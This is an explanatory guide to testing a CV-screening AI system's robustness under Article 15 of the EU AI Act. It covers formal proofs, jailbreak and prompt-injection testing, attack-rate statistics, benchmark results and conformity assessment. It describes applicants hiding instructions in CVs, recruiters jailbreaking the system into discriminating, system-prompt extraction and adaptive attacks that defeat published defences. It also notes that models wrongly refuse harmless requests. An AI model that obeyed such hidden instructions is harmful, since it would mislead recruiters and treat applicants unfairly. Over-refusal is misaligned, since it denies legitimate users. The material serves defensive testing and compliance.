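- *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) develops guaranteed bounds on the probability of rare unsafe outputs.

Bounds on probabilities could still be useful evidence. If the company could show that the chance of a malformed mark was below one in a million for a given application, that would be a stronger result than the rule of three gives for any practical number of runs. But it would have to repeat the calculation for each application.

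The company could prove more if a small network made the final decision. The competition's sentence-classification tasks use this design. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a network with 128 hidden units classifies them. The developers reworded each sentence in several ways, drew the smallest box containing the resulting numbers, and asked whether the network gives the same answer everywhere in the box. The answer was the same throughout 418 of the 1,080 boxes, even though the developers had trained the networks to resist attacks within such boxes.

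A counterexample is a point in the box that may not correspond to any real sentence. A proof doesn't cover rewordings that the language model places outside the box, and a CV containing hidden instructions could easily fall there. The proof also takes the language model's output as given, so it can't detect errors in how the model processes the CV.

### The value of a proof under Article 15

A formal proof is the strongest evidence of robustness a provider can have for the region of inputs it covers. It counts towards both paragraph 4 and paragraph 5 of Article 15, because it holds whether a fault or an attacker changed the input. A provider that relies on tests has to show separately that they cover faults and that they cover attacks.

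A proof of stability, like a stability test, doesn't show that the decision is right. Local proofs also leave some uncertainty about future inputs. The certified accuracy of 66.0% was measured on 10,000 images, so its 95% confidence interval extends about 0.9 points either side. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, while computers round. Ladner and colleagues warn that rounding can change results very close to a decision boundary, so a provider should be wary of a proof with almost no margin.

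Formal proof is worth doing when the network is small, its inputs are meaningful measurements, one wrong output could do serious harm, and the developer rarely retrains it. A network that helps control an electricity grid is a good candidate, and the competition's tools settled nearly all the properties of that kind. Another is a network in a medical device that calculates a dose from a few sensor readings. For a small credit-scoring network, the provider could try to prove that a higher income never lowers the score, whatever the other inputs. Aviation has supplied several of the standard test problems, but aviation law is in Section B of Annex I, so Article 15 doesn't apply directly to aircraft.

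Running the tools is probably a small part of the work for such systems. Engineers have to define the region and the property, which requires knowing about the sensors and the possible harm, and they may have to retrain the network if too many results are inconclusive. They should count every inconclusive result as unproved and report how many there are, because a provider that published only its proofs could make a weak network look strong.

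For the screening system, a proof about a small final network would be a useful addition, but the most likely attacks target the language model that reads the CV, so the company should spend most of its budget on testing that model.

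## Testing resistance to jailbreaks and prompt injection

The language model that reads the CVs is vulnerable to two kinds of attack that tests with bad scans or altered pixels don't cover. In a jailbreak, a user gets the model to do something its developers trained or instructed it not to do. For example, a recruiter might ask the screening system to leave out applicants who are likely to have children. In prompt injection, the model follows instructions hidden in material it processes, and the user may not know they are there. An applicant might attempt this by hiding instructions in a CV.

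Any provider whose high-risk system contains a language model should test the system's resistance to jailbreaks and prompt injection before placing it on the market. It should test again after changing the model, the software that extracts text from files, or the system prompt (the company's standing instructions to the model).

### Where the tests fall in the Act

Article 15 doesn't mention jailbreaks or prompt injection. Nolte and colleagues place jailbreaks closer to cybersecurity, which paragraph 5 covers, because a jailbreak exploits a model's weaknesses to get past its safety constraints. Prompt injection by an applicant fits paragraph 5 more easily because the applicant is an unauthorised third party. A recruiter is an authorised user, so a provider could argue that paragraph 5 doesn't cover a recruiter's jailbreak. The company should still test for it, because Article 9 requires providers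 to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse.

The draft cybersecurity standard prEN 18282 may weaken that argument. The Act leaves "model flaws" undefined, but CEN-CENELEC's draft defines a model flaw as an exploited weakness in a model's design, architecture, configuration or implementation, and counts system prompts as part of the configuration. On that definition, a system prompt could be a flaw that the provider has to deal with if a recruiter can easily persuade the model to ignore it.

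Article 55 sets separate duties for makers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Makers of these models must carry out and document adversarial testing, such as red-teaming, and ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. Recital 115 lists the circumvention of safety measures among the cybersecurity threats. Makers of other general-purpose models do not have these duties.

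Nolte and colleagues consider whether "adequate" in Article 55 means a lower level than "appropriate" in Article 15. A minimum level might make sense for a model with many uses, whose risks are hard to foresee. But the French, German, Spanish and Italian versions of the Act each use a single word for both, so the legislators probably didn't intend a difference.

Article 55 requires the tester to examine a model and the large-scale risks it could create, while Article 15 requires the tester to examine a finished system and its intended purpose. If the screening company builds on a model with systemic risk, the model's maker must comply with Article 55 and the company with Article 15.

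### Relying on the model maker's results

Model makers publish many of their test results for new models in reports called system cards. These reports are useful for choosing a model, but they can't replace tests of the finished system.

A model's behaviour depends on its instructions. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. On claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of such requests. The screening company writes its own system prompt, so neither result shows how its product behaves.

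The success rate of prompt injection can depend heavily on the setting in which a model is tested. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports no successful prompt injections in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in 78.6% of cases without the extra safeguards and 57.1% with them.

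Newer models do better. The Decoder reports that attacks on browser agents running Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 of Anthropic's test scenarios. By the rule of three, attacks could still succeed in up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios. The result also may not carry over to a system that reads CVs, since that task differs considerably from visiting websites.

Model makers also test for different harms, concentrating on requests for dangerous help, such as instructions for making weapons or breaking into computers. A model could refuse every such request and still follow an instruction in hidden text to raise an applicant's score, because a high score for an office job doesn't look dangerous.

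The company should use the written agreement that the amended Act requires to find out which version the maker tested, with what system prompt and safeguards, and how many attempts each attacker had. It should also ask which safeguards come with the model. OpenAI describes three layers of protection around its models: the model's own refusals, separate classifiers that look for abuse, and later detection and disruption of threats. A customer that builds its own product on a model shouldn't assume that all of these layers will protect that product.

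### Forbidden outcomes and likely attackers

A test needs a list of things that an attacker must not be able to achieve, and the company can derive the list from the system's intended purpose. Suppose the screening system also writes a short assessment of each applicant for the recruiter. The list might look like this:

| Forbidden outcome | Likely attacker | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| An "unsuitable" application becomes "suitable" | Applicant | Program compares the mark with that of a clean copy |
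| The assessment credits an applicant with something the visible CV doesn't show | Applicant | Person or language model compares the two |
| Another applicant's mark falls | Rival applicant | Program compares marks with and without the rival's file |
| The output reveals the system prompt or another applicant's data | Applicant or recruiter | Program searches for planted phrases; people check for paraphrases |
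| The system filters applicants by age, origin or family plans | Recruiter | People review the shortlist and the reasons given |

The fourth row belongs with confidentiality attacks, which the draft standard defines to include extracting system prompts. The third row matters only if the system ever processes several applications together, so the company should check whether it does before dropping the row.

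The company then has to state each attacker's knowledge and budget. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, a 2026 study of agents that use websites, describes three useful cases. A non-adaptive attacker doesn't know the defence and uses a fixed web page. An adaptive attacker can attack the defended agent for up to 10 rounds and learn from its responses. A transfer attacker reuses pages developed against another agent and can't query the target.

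Most applicants resemble the attacker in the transfer setting, because they send one application per vacancy and never see the score. A recruitment agency that submits hundreds of candidates and learns which ones get interviews is closer to an adaptive attacker. The company should also test against the adaptive attacker, because applicants share tricks online. If 1% of the 10,000 applicants for a popular vacancy hide instructions in their CVs, the system faces 100 attempts.

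### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

A fixed set of attacks takes little effort to run and repeat, so it suits a comparison of two versions of a system, but passing it is weak evidence that a defence works. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

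These attackers worked in a loop, proposing attacks, scoring the results and using the scores to improve the next attempt. Some were programs that used gradients, reinforcement learning or a search guided by a language model. Others were people, including more than 500 participants in an online contest. In the comparison between human and fixed attacks, the human attacks succeeded in every scenario and the fixed attacks in none.

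One of the defences repeats the user's request after the untrusted material to keep the model on task. The screening company might well repeat its instructions after each CV. Fixed attacks succeeded against defences of this kind as rarely as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power to find out whether each defence could be broken at all. Their attack success rates therefore don't predict how often an ordinary applicant would succeed. They also tested each defence separately, so a system with several layers might hold up better. A provider who makes that argument needs to test the layers together against an attacker who knows about all of them.

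The company should run a fixed set of attacks before every release and bring in adaptive attackers before the first release and after major changes. Testers can add each successful attack to the fixed set. They should hold some attacks back from the developers, as with the makes of scanner.

### Wrongful refusals

A system can resist every attack by refusing every request. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) notes that such a system is only trivially safe, and that developers may train models to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, including harmless requests. It recommends reading safety scores alongside capability scores.

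A model can become harder to misuse but less helpful with legitimate requests. In Anthropic's tests on cyber-related coding tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

The harmless cases for the screening system should include files that resemble attacks. For example, scanning software often adds an invisible layer of text to a document to make it searchable, and an applicant for a security job may describe their work on prompt injection. The testers should run such files through the system and count every refusal, lower mark or transfer to a recruiter that the harmless text causes.

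Even a small false positive rate affects many honest applicants. Suppose 100 of 10,000 applicants hide instructions in their files, and a detector catches 95 of them but also flags 2% of the other 9,900. It flags 293 files, and 198 of them, about two thirds, come from honest applicants. The company can't treat a flag as proof of cheating, so all flagged files should go to a recruiter unmarked, as unreadable scans do.

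### Calculating the attack success rate

As in the test with altered CVs, the company needs attack success rates both per attempt and per goal. The rate per goal is the share of goals that an attacker reaches at least once within a set number of attempts.

Suppose the company sets 50 goals for its test of the written assessments. Each goal is to make an assessment give a specific false impression of one applicant, such as that they have a qualification the visible CV doesn't mention. Testers make 20 attempts at each goal, hiding different instructions in the file. A second language model judges whether each attempt succeeded.

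The judge counts 30 successes in 1,000 attempts, spread over 8 goals. The rate is 3.0% per attempt and 16% per goal.

If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of reaching a goal within K attempts would be:

P(success within K attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

With p = 0.03 and K = 20, this is about 46%, or 23 of the 50 goals. The testers achieved only 8, so the weakness is concentrated in a few goals. On those 8, nearly one in five attempts succeeded (30 of 160). The company should look for what these goals have in common. Perhaps all eight CVs share a layout that causes the converter to pass hidden text to the model. If so, one repair might remove most of the problem.

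Attacks could still succeed on the other 42 goals, because 20 failed attempts at a goal rule out only success rates above about 15% (by the rule of three).

Claude Opus 4.6 shows a similar pattern in the graphical interface, where attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, success within 200 would be almost certain. The lower figure suggests that some scenarios were much harder than others.

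An attacker can also succeed by repeating the same input, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, a small and old model, without any jailbreak. None succeeded when the model answered each request once. When it answered each request 100 times, their strictest automated judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. An informal check by hand found one for about 42%.

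The screening company should therefore run each hidden instruction several times with the settings it will use in practice. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting how the attack success rate grows with the number of attempts. The company could give the rate for each of the 50 goals after 1, 5, 10 and 20 attempts, so that readers can use the figure for the number of attempts a real attacker would make.

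### Correcting for the judge

The judge makes mistakes, and these can easily outnumber the real successes. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the relation between the observed rate and the true one:

observed rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

TPR, the true positive rate, is the judge's recall. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of failed attempts that it wrongly counts as successes. Solving for the true rate gives:

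true rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

If the judge catches 90% of real successes and wrongly flags 2% of failures, the true rate in the example is (0.03 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or about 1.1%. About 11 attempts really succeeded. The judge caught 10 of them and wrongly flagged about 20 failed attempts. If the company applies its 1% limit on hidden text to the assessments too, the system still narrowly fails.

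This correction is very sensitive to the FPR when successes are rare. With an FPR of 1%, the true rate would be 2.2%, and with an FPR of 3% it would be zero. The company can't easily measure the FPR that precisely. If it checked 200 failed attempts by hand and found that the judge had flagged 4 as successes, the estimate would be 2%, with a 95% interval of 0.8% to 5.0%.

The rate per goal is even more sensitive to false alarms, because the judge has 20 chances to raise one on each goal. If its mistakes were independent, a system that resisted every attack would still appear to fail on 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, of its goals. In the example, only 8 goals have any flags, so either the false alarms are concentrated on a few goals or the 2% estimate is too high. The formula can't show which of the 8 goals an attacker actually reached.

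The best remedy is for people to read all 30 flagged assessments, which would probably take an hour or two. They should also read a random sample of the other 970 to look for successful attacks that the judge missed. Where a program can check the outcome, as with a changed mark, the company doesn't need a language model as judge.

### Why published rates are rarely comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues say attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare and each rate is a valid measurement of its quantity. Many published comparisons fail at least one of these conditions.

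One study reported 89% success for a new jailbreak method and 31% for an older one, but it allowed the new method 392 attempts at each request and the older one only a single attempt. With 392 independent attempts, even a method that works 1% of the time would succeed on 98% of requests. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 unaltered requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, using a setting that makes answers more random. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests, close to the 88% that another study reported for its best jailbreak on that model. The two studies used different judges, so this comparison is also only approximate.

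The method used to judge whether jailbreaks succeed can reverse their ranking. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight types of jailbreak on three small models. Translating requests into less common languages had the highest success rate, 96.0%, when the judge only looked for refusal phrases, but the lowest, 2.7%, when a language model judged whether the answers were specific and convincing. For one of the models, 31 of the 50 selected answers only translated the request back into English.

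Even the requests used to test jailbreaks may not measure what they are supposed to measure. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests, from a widely used set, that were meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activities. They judged that answering one would clearly break the rules, answering seven would be borderline and answering two would be allowed.

Using the same judge to score attacks on two systems doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attackers actually succeed half the time against both systems, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's outputs correctly. It misses more successes on one system and raises more false alarms on the other, so the measured success rates are 46% and 60%.

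These objections apply to success rates, but red-teaming can also find specific weaknesses. A single confirmed success shows that a weakness exists, however many attempts were made, and the screening company can repair it without knowing exactly how common it is.

### Five results for one model

Recent results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depend heavily on the test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's own rates from August 2026 and warns that they don't measure the probability of a breach in real use. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces results from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. OpenAI has also published the share of cyber-related jailbreak requests that GPT-5.6 Sol refused.

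The remaining figure comes from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI. FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker using its software would have to spend to find a "universal jailbreak", which it defines as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or hacking.

| Source | Attack on GPT-5.6 Sol | Result |
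|---|---|---|
| TechRepublic | Direct attacks by OpenAI's own attack program | 0.05% succeeded |
| TechRepublic | Instructions hidden in material for agents | 3.77% succeeded on average |
| Schneier on Security | Gray Swan's hidden instructions, up to 15 attempts | 20.0% succeeded |
| OpenAI | Jailbreaks asking for forbidden cyber help | Model refused 59% |
| *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* | Search for a universal jailbreak | None found; estimated cost above $14,000 |

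A supplier could quote the first figure and a critic the third, and both would be accurate. The last two rows seem to conflict, since a model that refuses only 59% of requests sounds easy to jailbreak. This is most likely because OpenAI's figure covers only the model's own refusals, while FAR.AI tested the model together with its safeguards. The requests and attacks also differed.

OpenAI reports that the next model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of the time on the same cyber tests. In its system card, OpenAI attributes the greater resistance to new training techniques and reports that it extends to longer sequences of actions. This is real progress in resisting people who seek help with hacking, but it is weak evidence that the model would resist instructions hidden in a CV.

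The cost of breaking a defence is a promising measure for Article 15 because it can be compared with what an attacker stands to gain. FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 for $58 and for Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack. An applicant might spend $58 on a jailbreak to get a well-paid job, but probably not $14,000. However, the figures assume an attacker with little skill, and an expert found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks for some models. FAR.AI describes its leaderboard as a floor, not a certificate of safety.

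### Contests and the MLCommons benchmark

Large public contests provide the best evidence on skilled human attackers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on one such contest, which Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart CAISI and several model makers. The UK institute helped design the scenarios, and both institutes received the full data.

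The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. They had to hide instructions in an email, file or web page so that an AI agent would take a specified harmful action. In most scenarios, the agent's final answer also had to give the user no sign of what had happened. A program usually checked the action, and a language model scored the answer. The same method would suit the screening system, where a program can check the mark and a language model can score the assessment.

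Participants succeeded 8,648 times, and every model failed sometimes. Their success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the contest, so there was no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

The low percentages depend partly on the denominator. Participants could try an attack, look at the response and decide whether to submit it for judging. They submitted 67,634 attacks, of which 12.8% succeeded, compared with 3.2% of all attempts. Participants also chose their own targets, and a few skilled people strongly influenced the results. On the other hand, they could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which real attackers seldom do.

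Gray Swan has repeated the contest with newer models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026 and a three-week contest with prizes for attacks on agents as companies deploy them. The three-week contest is closer to what Article 15 requires, because participants attack the finished product. Schneier on Security reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 in the Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts, the lowest rates of any model tested. Anthropic published those figures itself, but the gap to GPT-5.6 Sol's 20.0% is too large to dismiss for that reason.

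The industry consortium MLCommons tests models against a fixed set of jailbreaks. For version 1.0 of its benchmark, Maple and colleagues sent 264 harmful requests in 11 categories, such as violent crime and hate, to eight open-weight models (models that anyone can download), both in plain form and rewritten with known jailbreaks. The jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65%, an increase of 7.57 percentage points that they call the resilience gap. Jailbreaks based on role-play and templates succeeded most often, in 35.7% of cases, while those that disguised the text with unusual encodings or small changes succeeded in 12% to 15%.

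Like the company's test with scans, the benchmark compares results in pairs. A low rate of unsafe responses to plain requests does not guarantee resistance to attack. For requests about violent crime, the rate rose from 1.56% to 16.67% under attack.

The benchmark's judge is much less convincing. When Maple and colleagues compared it with human labels, it missed 16.4% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. A judge with those error rates would label at least 37.9% of responses unsafe, even for a perfectly safe model. The reported rate is only 18.65%, and correcting it for the judge's errors gives an impossible true rate of about minus 42%.

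The error rates on the 859 labelled responses evidently don't carry over to the benchmark as a whole. The labelled set came from only 15 requests and a different group of models, and it may have contained fewer plain refusals, which are easy to judge. The screening company should therefore measure its judge's errors on a random sample of responses from its own test.

Maple and colleagues acknowledge that the absolute rates are imprecise but consider the judge stable enough to rank models. Such rankings would be reliable only if the judge's errors were similar for every model, which they don't claim. Three of the eight models appeared safer under attack than without it. Those models may have detected the jailbreaks or failed to understand them, or the judge may have misclassified their answers. Version 1.1 is to have a better judge and more human labels.

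The benchmark's scope is a bigger limitation for the screening company. It covers single text requests from a user and leaves out systems that use tools, so it doesn't test resistance to instructions hidden in documents. None of its 11 categories concerns an unfair shortlist.

### What the testing standards offer

prEN 18282 gives providers a vocabulary and an order of work. It distinguishes direct prompt injection, in which the attacker gives instructions to the system directly, from indirect prompt injection, in which the instructions arrive in a document or web page. Besides the headings on adversarial and poisoning tests, its contents list has headings for threats to generative AI, for events in the life cycle that call for new tests, and for red-team testing.

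It probably won't explain in detail how to design a red-team test. The clauses on exploiting the model, red-team testing and acceptance criteria all begin on the same page, so neither of the first two can be longer than a few paragraphs. A provider will still have to choose the goals, the attackers' budget and the judge.

The ISO/IEC 42119 series covers the testing of AI systems in general, and its Part 7 covers red-teaming. It can help a company plan the work and describe it in terms an assessor will recognise. Like the ISO/IEC 24029 series, it creates no presumption of conformity.

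The company therefore has to write its own acceptance criteria. Besides its existing limit of 1% of attempts with hidden text, it might allow attacks to succeed on at most 5% of goals within 20 attempts, and allow the system to wrongly flag at most 2% of harmless files. Even if every attack failed, 50 goals would be too few to support the 5% limit with 95% confidence. The company would need about 60, and more if it wanted to allow for one successful attack.

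## Assembling the evidence file and passing conformity assessment

Test results become legal evidence when the provider puts them into the technical documentation, the file that Article 11 requires before a high-risk system goes on the market. The file must show that the system meets the Act's requirements and give authorities enough information to check this. The provider must keep the file up to date and retain it for ten years after the system goes on the market.

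### What the file must contain

The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the minimum contents. These points bear most directly on Article 15:

- **Point 2(g):** the testing procedures and data, the metrics for accuracy and robustness, any potentially discriminatory impacts, the test logs, and all test reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons".
- **Point 2(h):** the cybersecurity measures.
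- **Point 3:** the expected accuracy, both overall and for specific groups, and foreseeable unintended outcomes.
- **Point 4:** why the performance metrics suit this system.
- **Point 7:** the harmonised standards the provider applied. If it applied none, it must describe its own solutions in detail and list any other standards it used.

The word "all" in point 2(g) means that the file must include the reports of failed tests. It must also include the logs, which record the results of every run, such as the score for each scanned CV. An assessor should be able to recalculate the figures in a report from its log.

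The attack tests belong in the file because point 2(g) also covers metrics for the Act's other requirements, including cybersecurity. Point 2(h) mentions cybersecurity measures but not tests of them.

The screening company will have to write the most for point 7 as long as no harmonised standard covers accuracy or robustness. It should include ISO/IEC 24029 and DIN SPEC 92001-2 in the list of other standards. Point 2(b) requires a description of decisions about trade-offs, so the company should record there why it chose a converter that discards invisible text over a hardened model that would reject more suitable applicants.

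The European Union's 2026 amendment lets small and medium-sized companies, and the slightly larger "small mid-caps", give the Annex IV information on a simplified form. They will still have to do the same testing. Notified bodies, the independent organisations that carry out some conformity assessments, must accept the form, but the amendment sets no deadline for the Commission to produce it.

### A usable test record

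The Act doesn't prescribe a format for test reports. After version 3.1 of the screening system failed its test on poor scans, the company began sending low-resolution files to a recruiter and tested again. Its record, with invented figures, might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Version 3.2, with the version numbers of the language model, system prompt and PDF converter |
| Claim | On scans at 100 to 200 dots per inch, recall falls by at most 5 points |
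| Threshold | Set on 11 January 2027; the whole 95% interval must lie below 5 points |
| Data | 1,000 new suitable applications from 60 vacancies, printed and scanned on four office machines |
| Method | Each scan compared with its clean original; files below 150 dots per inch go to a recruiter |
| Result | Recall 85.0% on clean files and 83.0% on scans; 45 applicants lost, 25 gained; drop of 2.0 points (interval 0.4 to 3.6) |
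| Decision | Pass, 8 March 2027. Version 3.1 failed on 9 February with a drop of 7.0 points; report attached |
| Remaining risk | A net loss of about 2 in every 100 suitable applicants with poor scans |
| Owner | Head of product, who accepted the risk on 10 March and will review it in September |
| Signature | Head of testing |

The record has to show that the company set the threshold before the test. A typed date is easy to change afterwards, so an electronic signature or an entry in a version-control system is better evidence. The person accountable for the remaining risk should have the authority to stop the sale.

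The test record needs a version number for every component that can change the result. If it lists only "version 3.2" and the supplier later updates the language model, nobody can tell which model passed the test.

### From Article 15 to the evidence

The table links each part of Article 15 to evidence from the screening system and shows where that evidence goes in the file. It omits paragraph 2 because that paragraph places a duty only on the Commission.

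| Article 15 | Evidence | Annex IV |
|---|---|---|
| (1) Appropriate level | Thresholds and their justification; results for recruiters and the old keyword filter on the same test | 3, 4, 5 |
| (1) Consistent performance | Results by version and by month, compared with a fixed minimum | 6, 9 |
| (3) Declared accuracy | Instructions for use, with each figure traceable to a signed report | 1(h), 2(g), 3 |
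| (4) Errors and faults | Tests with poor scans, typing errors, unusual layouts and combinations of these | 2(g) |
| (4) Technical and organisational measures | Tests of the trigger that sends files to recruiters, and of recruiters under a realistic workload | 2(e), 2(g) |
| (4) Feedback loops | Rules for retraining; results for each version on a fixed test set, by age group | 2(f), 2(g) |
| (5) Data and model poisoning | Origin of the training data, checksums, trigger tests, supplier's answers | 2(a), 2(d), 2(h) |
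| (5) Adversarial examples and evasion | Success rates of adaptive attacks on the whole system, per attempt and per application | 2(g), 2(h) |
| (5) Confidentiality attacks | Attempts to extract the system prompt or another applicant's data | 2(g), 2(h) |
| (5) Model flaws | Known weaknesses of the model and its configuration, with the repair or the reason for accepting each | 2(h), 5 |

Prompt injection has no row of its own because Article 15 doesn't name it. The company can file prompt injection results under evasion, as long as it explains this choice and follows it in every version of the file.

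### Who carries out the assessment

Conformity assessment is the procedure that shows, before a system goes on the market, that it meets the Act's requirements. Who carries it out depends on the kind of system:

| System | Assessor | Effect of having no accuracy or robustness standard |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III, points 2 to 8, such as employment, education and credit | The provider alone | Same assessor, but no presumption of conformity |
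| Annex III, point 1 (biometrics) | The provider or a notified body, at the provider's choice, if it has fully applied harmonised standards | A notified body is compulsory |
| Products under Annex I, Section A | Whoever the product's own law requires | The manufacturer can't use an option to assess itself on the basis of standards |

Employment is point 4 of Annex III, so the screening company assesses itself under Annex VI, and nobody outside the company has to read the file before the first sale. The company checks that its quality management system meets Article 17, that the file shows compliance with the requirements, and that its development process and monitoring match what the file describes. It then signs the EU declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking and registers the system in an EU database.

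Under this route, a company with a financial interest in passing judges its own evidence, which is an obvious weakness. The main argument for it is that outside assessment of every high-risk system would need many more qualified assessors. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, the Commission may extend outside assessment to the other Annex III systems, but must first consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

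The provider of a biometric system must use a notified body if harmonised standards don't exist and the Commission hasn't adopted common specifications (its own technical rules) to replace them. The same applies if the provider has followed only part of a standard. Following EN 18286, on quality management, doesn't remove this requirement. Where the Commission has published a standard with a restriction, the notified body need only assess the restricted part. Article 43 sets no similar limit for a missing standard, so even one missing standard probably means a full assessment.

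According to the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, the notified body examines both the quality management system and the technical documentation. Where necessary, it gets full access to the training, validation and test data. It may ask for more evidence or more tests. If it isn't satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself. It can obtain the trained model and its parameters, but only on a reasoned request and after all other reasonable means have failed.

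The body then issues a certificate or gives detailed reasons for refusing one. If the training data don't meet the Act's requirements, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. After certification, the body carries out periodic audits and may test the system again. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

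Annex I products follow the procedure in their own sector's law, with the AI Act's requirements added. For example, the body that assesses a tumour detector as a medical device also examines its Article 15 evidence. The EU's amendment rewrote this part of Article 43 and added an assessment of the quality management system. The Commission's *Article 43* page still shows the old text, so manufacturers need the amending regulation for the current wording.

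Some product laws, such as the one on toys, let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. The amended Act preserves that choice, and adding a high-risk AI component doesn't by itself make outside assessment compulsory. But manufacturers may use the option only if harmonised standards or common specifications also cover all the AI Act's technical requirements, so they can't use it until those standards or specifications cover accuracy and robustness. A system that falls under both annexes follows the product procedure.

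### Finding a notified body

The certification company DEKRA announced in March 2026 that it was the first organisation officially authorised to assess biometric systems, according to Biometric Update's *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems*. Others may have been authorised since, and the Commission's public database, NANDO, has the current list and total.

A provider also needs to check the scope of a body's designation. The European Union's amendment introduced codes for this scope in July 2026, after DEKRA's announcement. Some codes cover the system's use, such as remote identification, biometric categorisation or emotion recognition, and others cover its technology, such as audio, images or generative AI. A body with codes for identifying faces in images may therefore be unable to assess software that detects emotions in voices.

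Bodies that already assess Annex I products may also assess the AI requirements, if their existing designation included checks of their independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Recital 18 describes this interim power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, but the article gives only the application deadline. If the power does last only 18 months, it would end about six months before Article 15 applies to these products, so a manufacturer should ask its usual body whether it has applied for designation.

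### Showing cybersecurity by other means

Under Article 42, a system certified under the EU's Cybersecurity Act is presumed to conform only with the cybersecurity requirements that the certificate covers. If the screening company's certificate covered only encryption and access control, the company would still have to show separately that its system resists hidden instructions and poisoned data.

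Under recital 19, the new paragraph on the Cyber Resilience Act exempts a provider only from those requirements that the declaration of conformity under that Act covers, although the paragraph itself reads like a complete exemption. A provider who relies on it should add the declaration to the file and check that the tests supporting the declaration include attacks specific to AI.

### What authorities can demand

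National market surveillance authorities check systems after they reach the market. Under Article 74 of the Act, they can obtain full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and test data, as far as is relevant and necessary for their task. They can obtain source code only if they need it to assess conformity and if tests and checks based on the documentation and data have been exhausted or proved insufficient.

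The article doesn't mention model parameters, which Annex VII expressly allows notified bodies to access. It is unclear whether "source code" includes them. The screening company couldn't supply the parameters of a rented model anyway, so it should make sure its agreement with the supplier allows an authority to run tests.

Authorities also have the general powers in the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance. They can inspect premises without notice, buy products under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them. An inspector could pose as an employer, subscribe to the screening service and send it CVs with hidden text. If recall in such a test is lower than declared, the company will need its logs to explain why.

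Bodies that protect fundamental rights can also obtain the file. Since the 2026 amendment, their requests under the AI Act go to the market surveillance authority, which must get the documents from the provider if necessary. They can still ask the provider directly if other laws give them that power. An equality body investigating age discrimination could see the lower recall for applicants aged 50 or over. If the documents aren't enough, it can ask the authority to organise a technical test.

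The Commission's AI Office, rather than a national authority, supervises a system if the same company or group makes both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on. Exceptions include Annex I products and critical infrastructure. The AI Office can enter premises, copy data, seal records and order a company to explain its system. It can also impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company refuses to cooperate. The screening company rents its model from an unrelated supplier, so it deals with a national authority.

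### When a change requires a new assessment

Evidence applies to the version that the provider tested. Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. The Act defines this as a change after release that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose. For example, extending the screening system from office jobs to nursing would alter its purpose.

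An updated language model is harder to classify. Suppose the supplier retires the old model, and the company tests its successor on the same 2,000 applications. Recall rises from 85.0% to 87.0%, but in the test with hidden text, successful attempts rise from 30 to 100 out of 4,000, or from 0.75% to 2.5%, which is above the 1% limit. The system no longer meets its security claim, so the company can't release the update without a repair.

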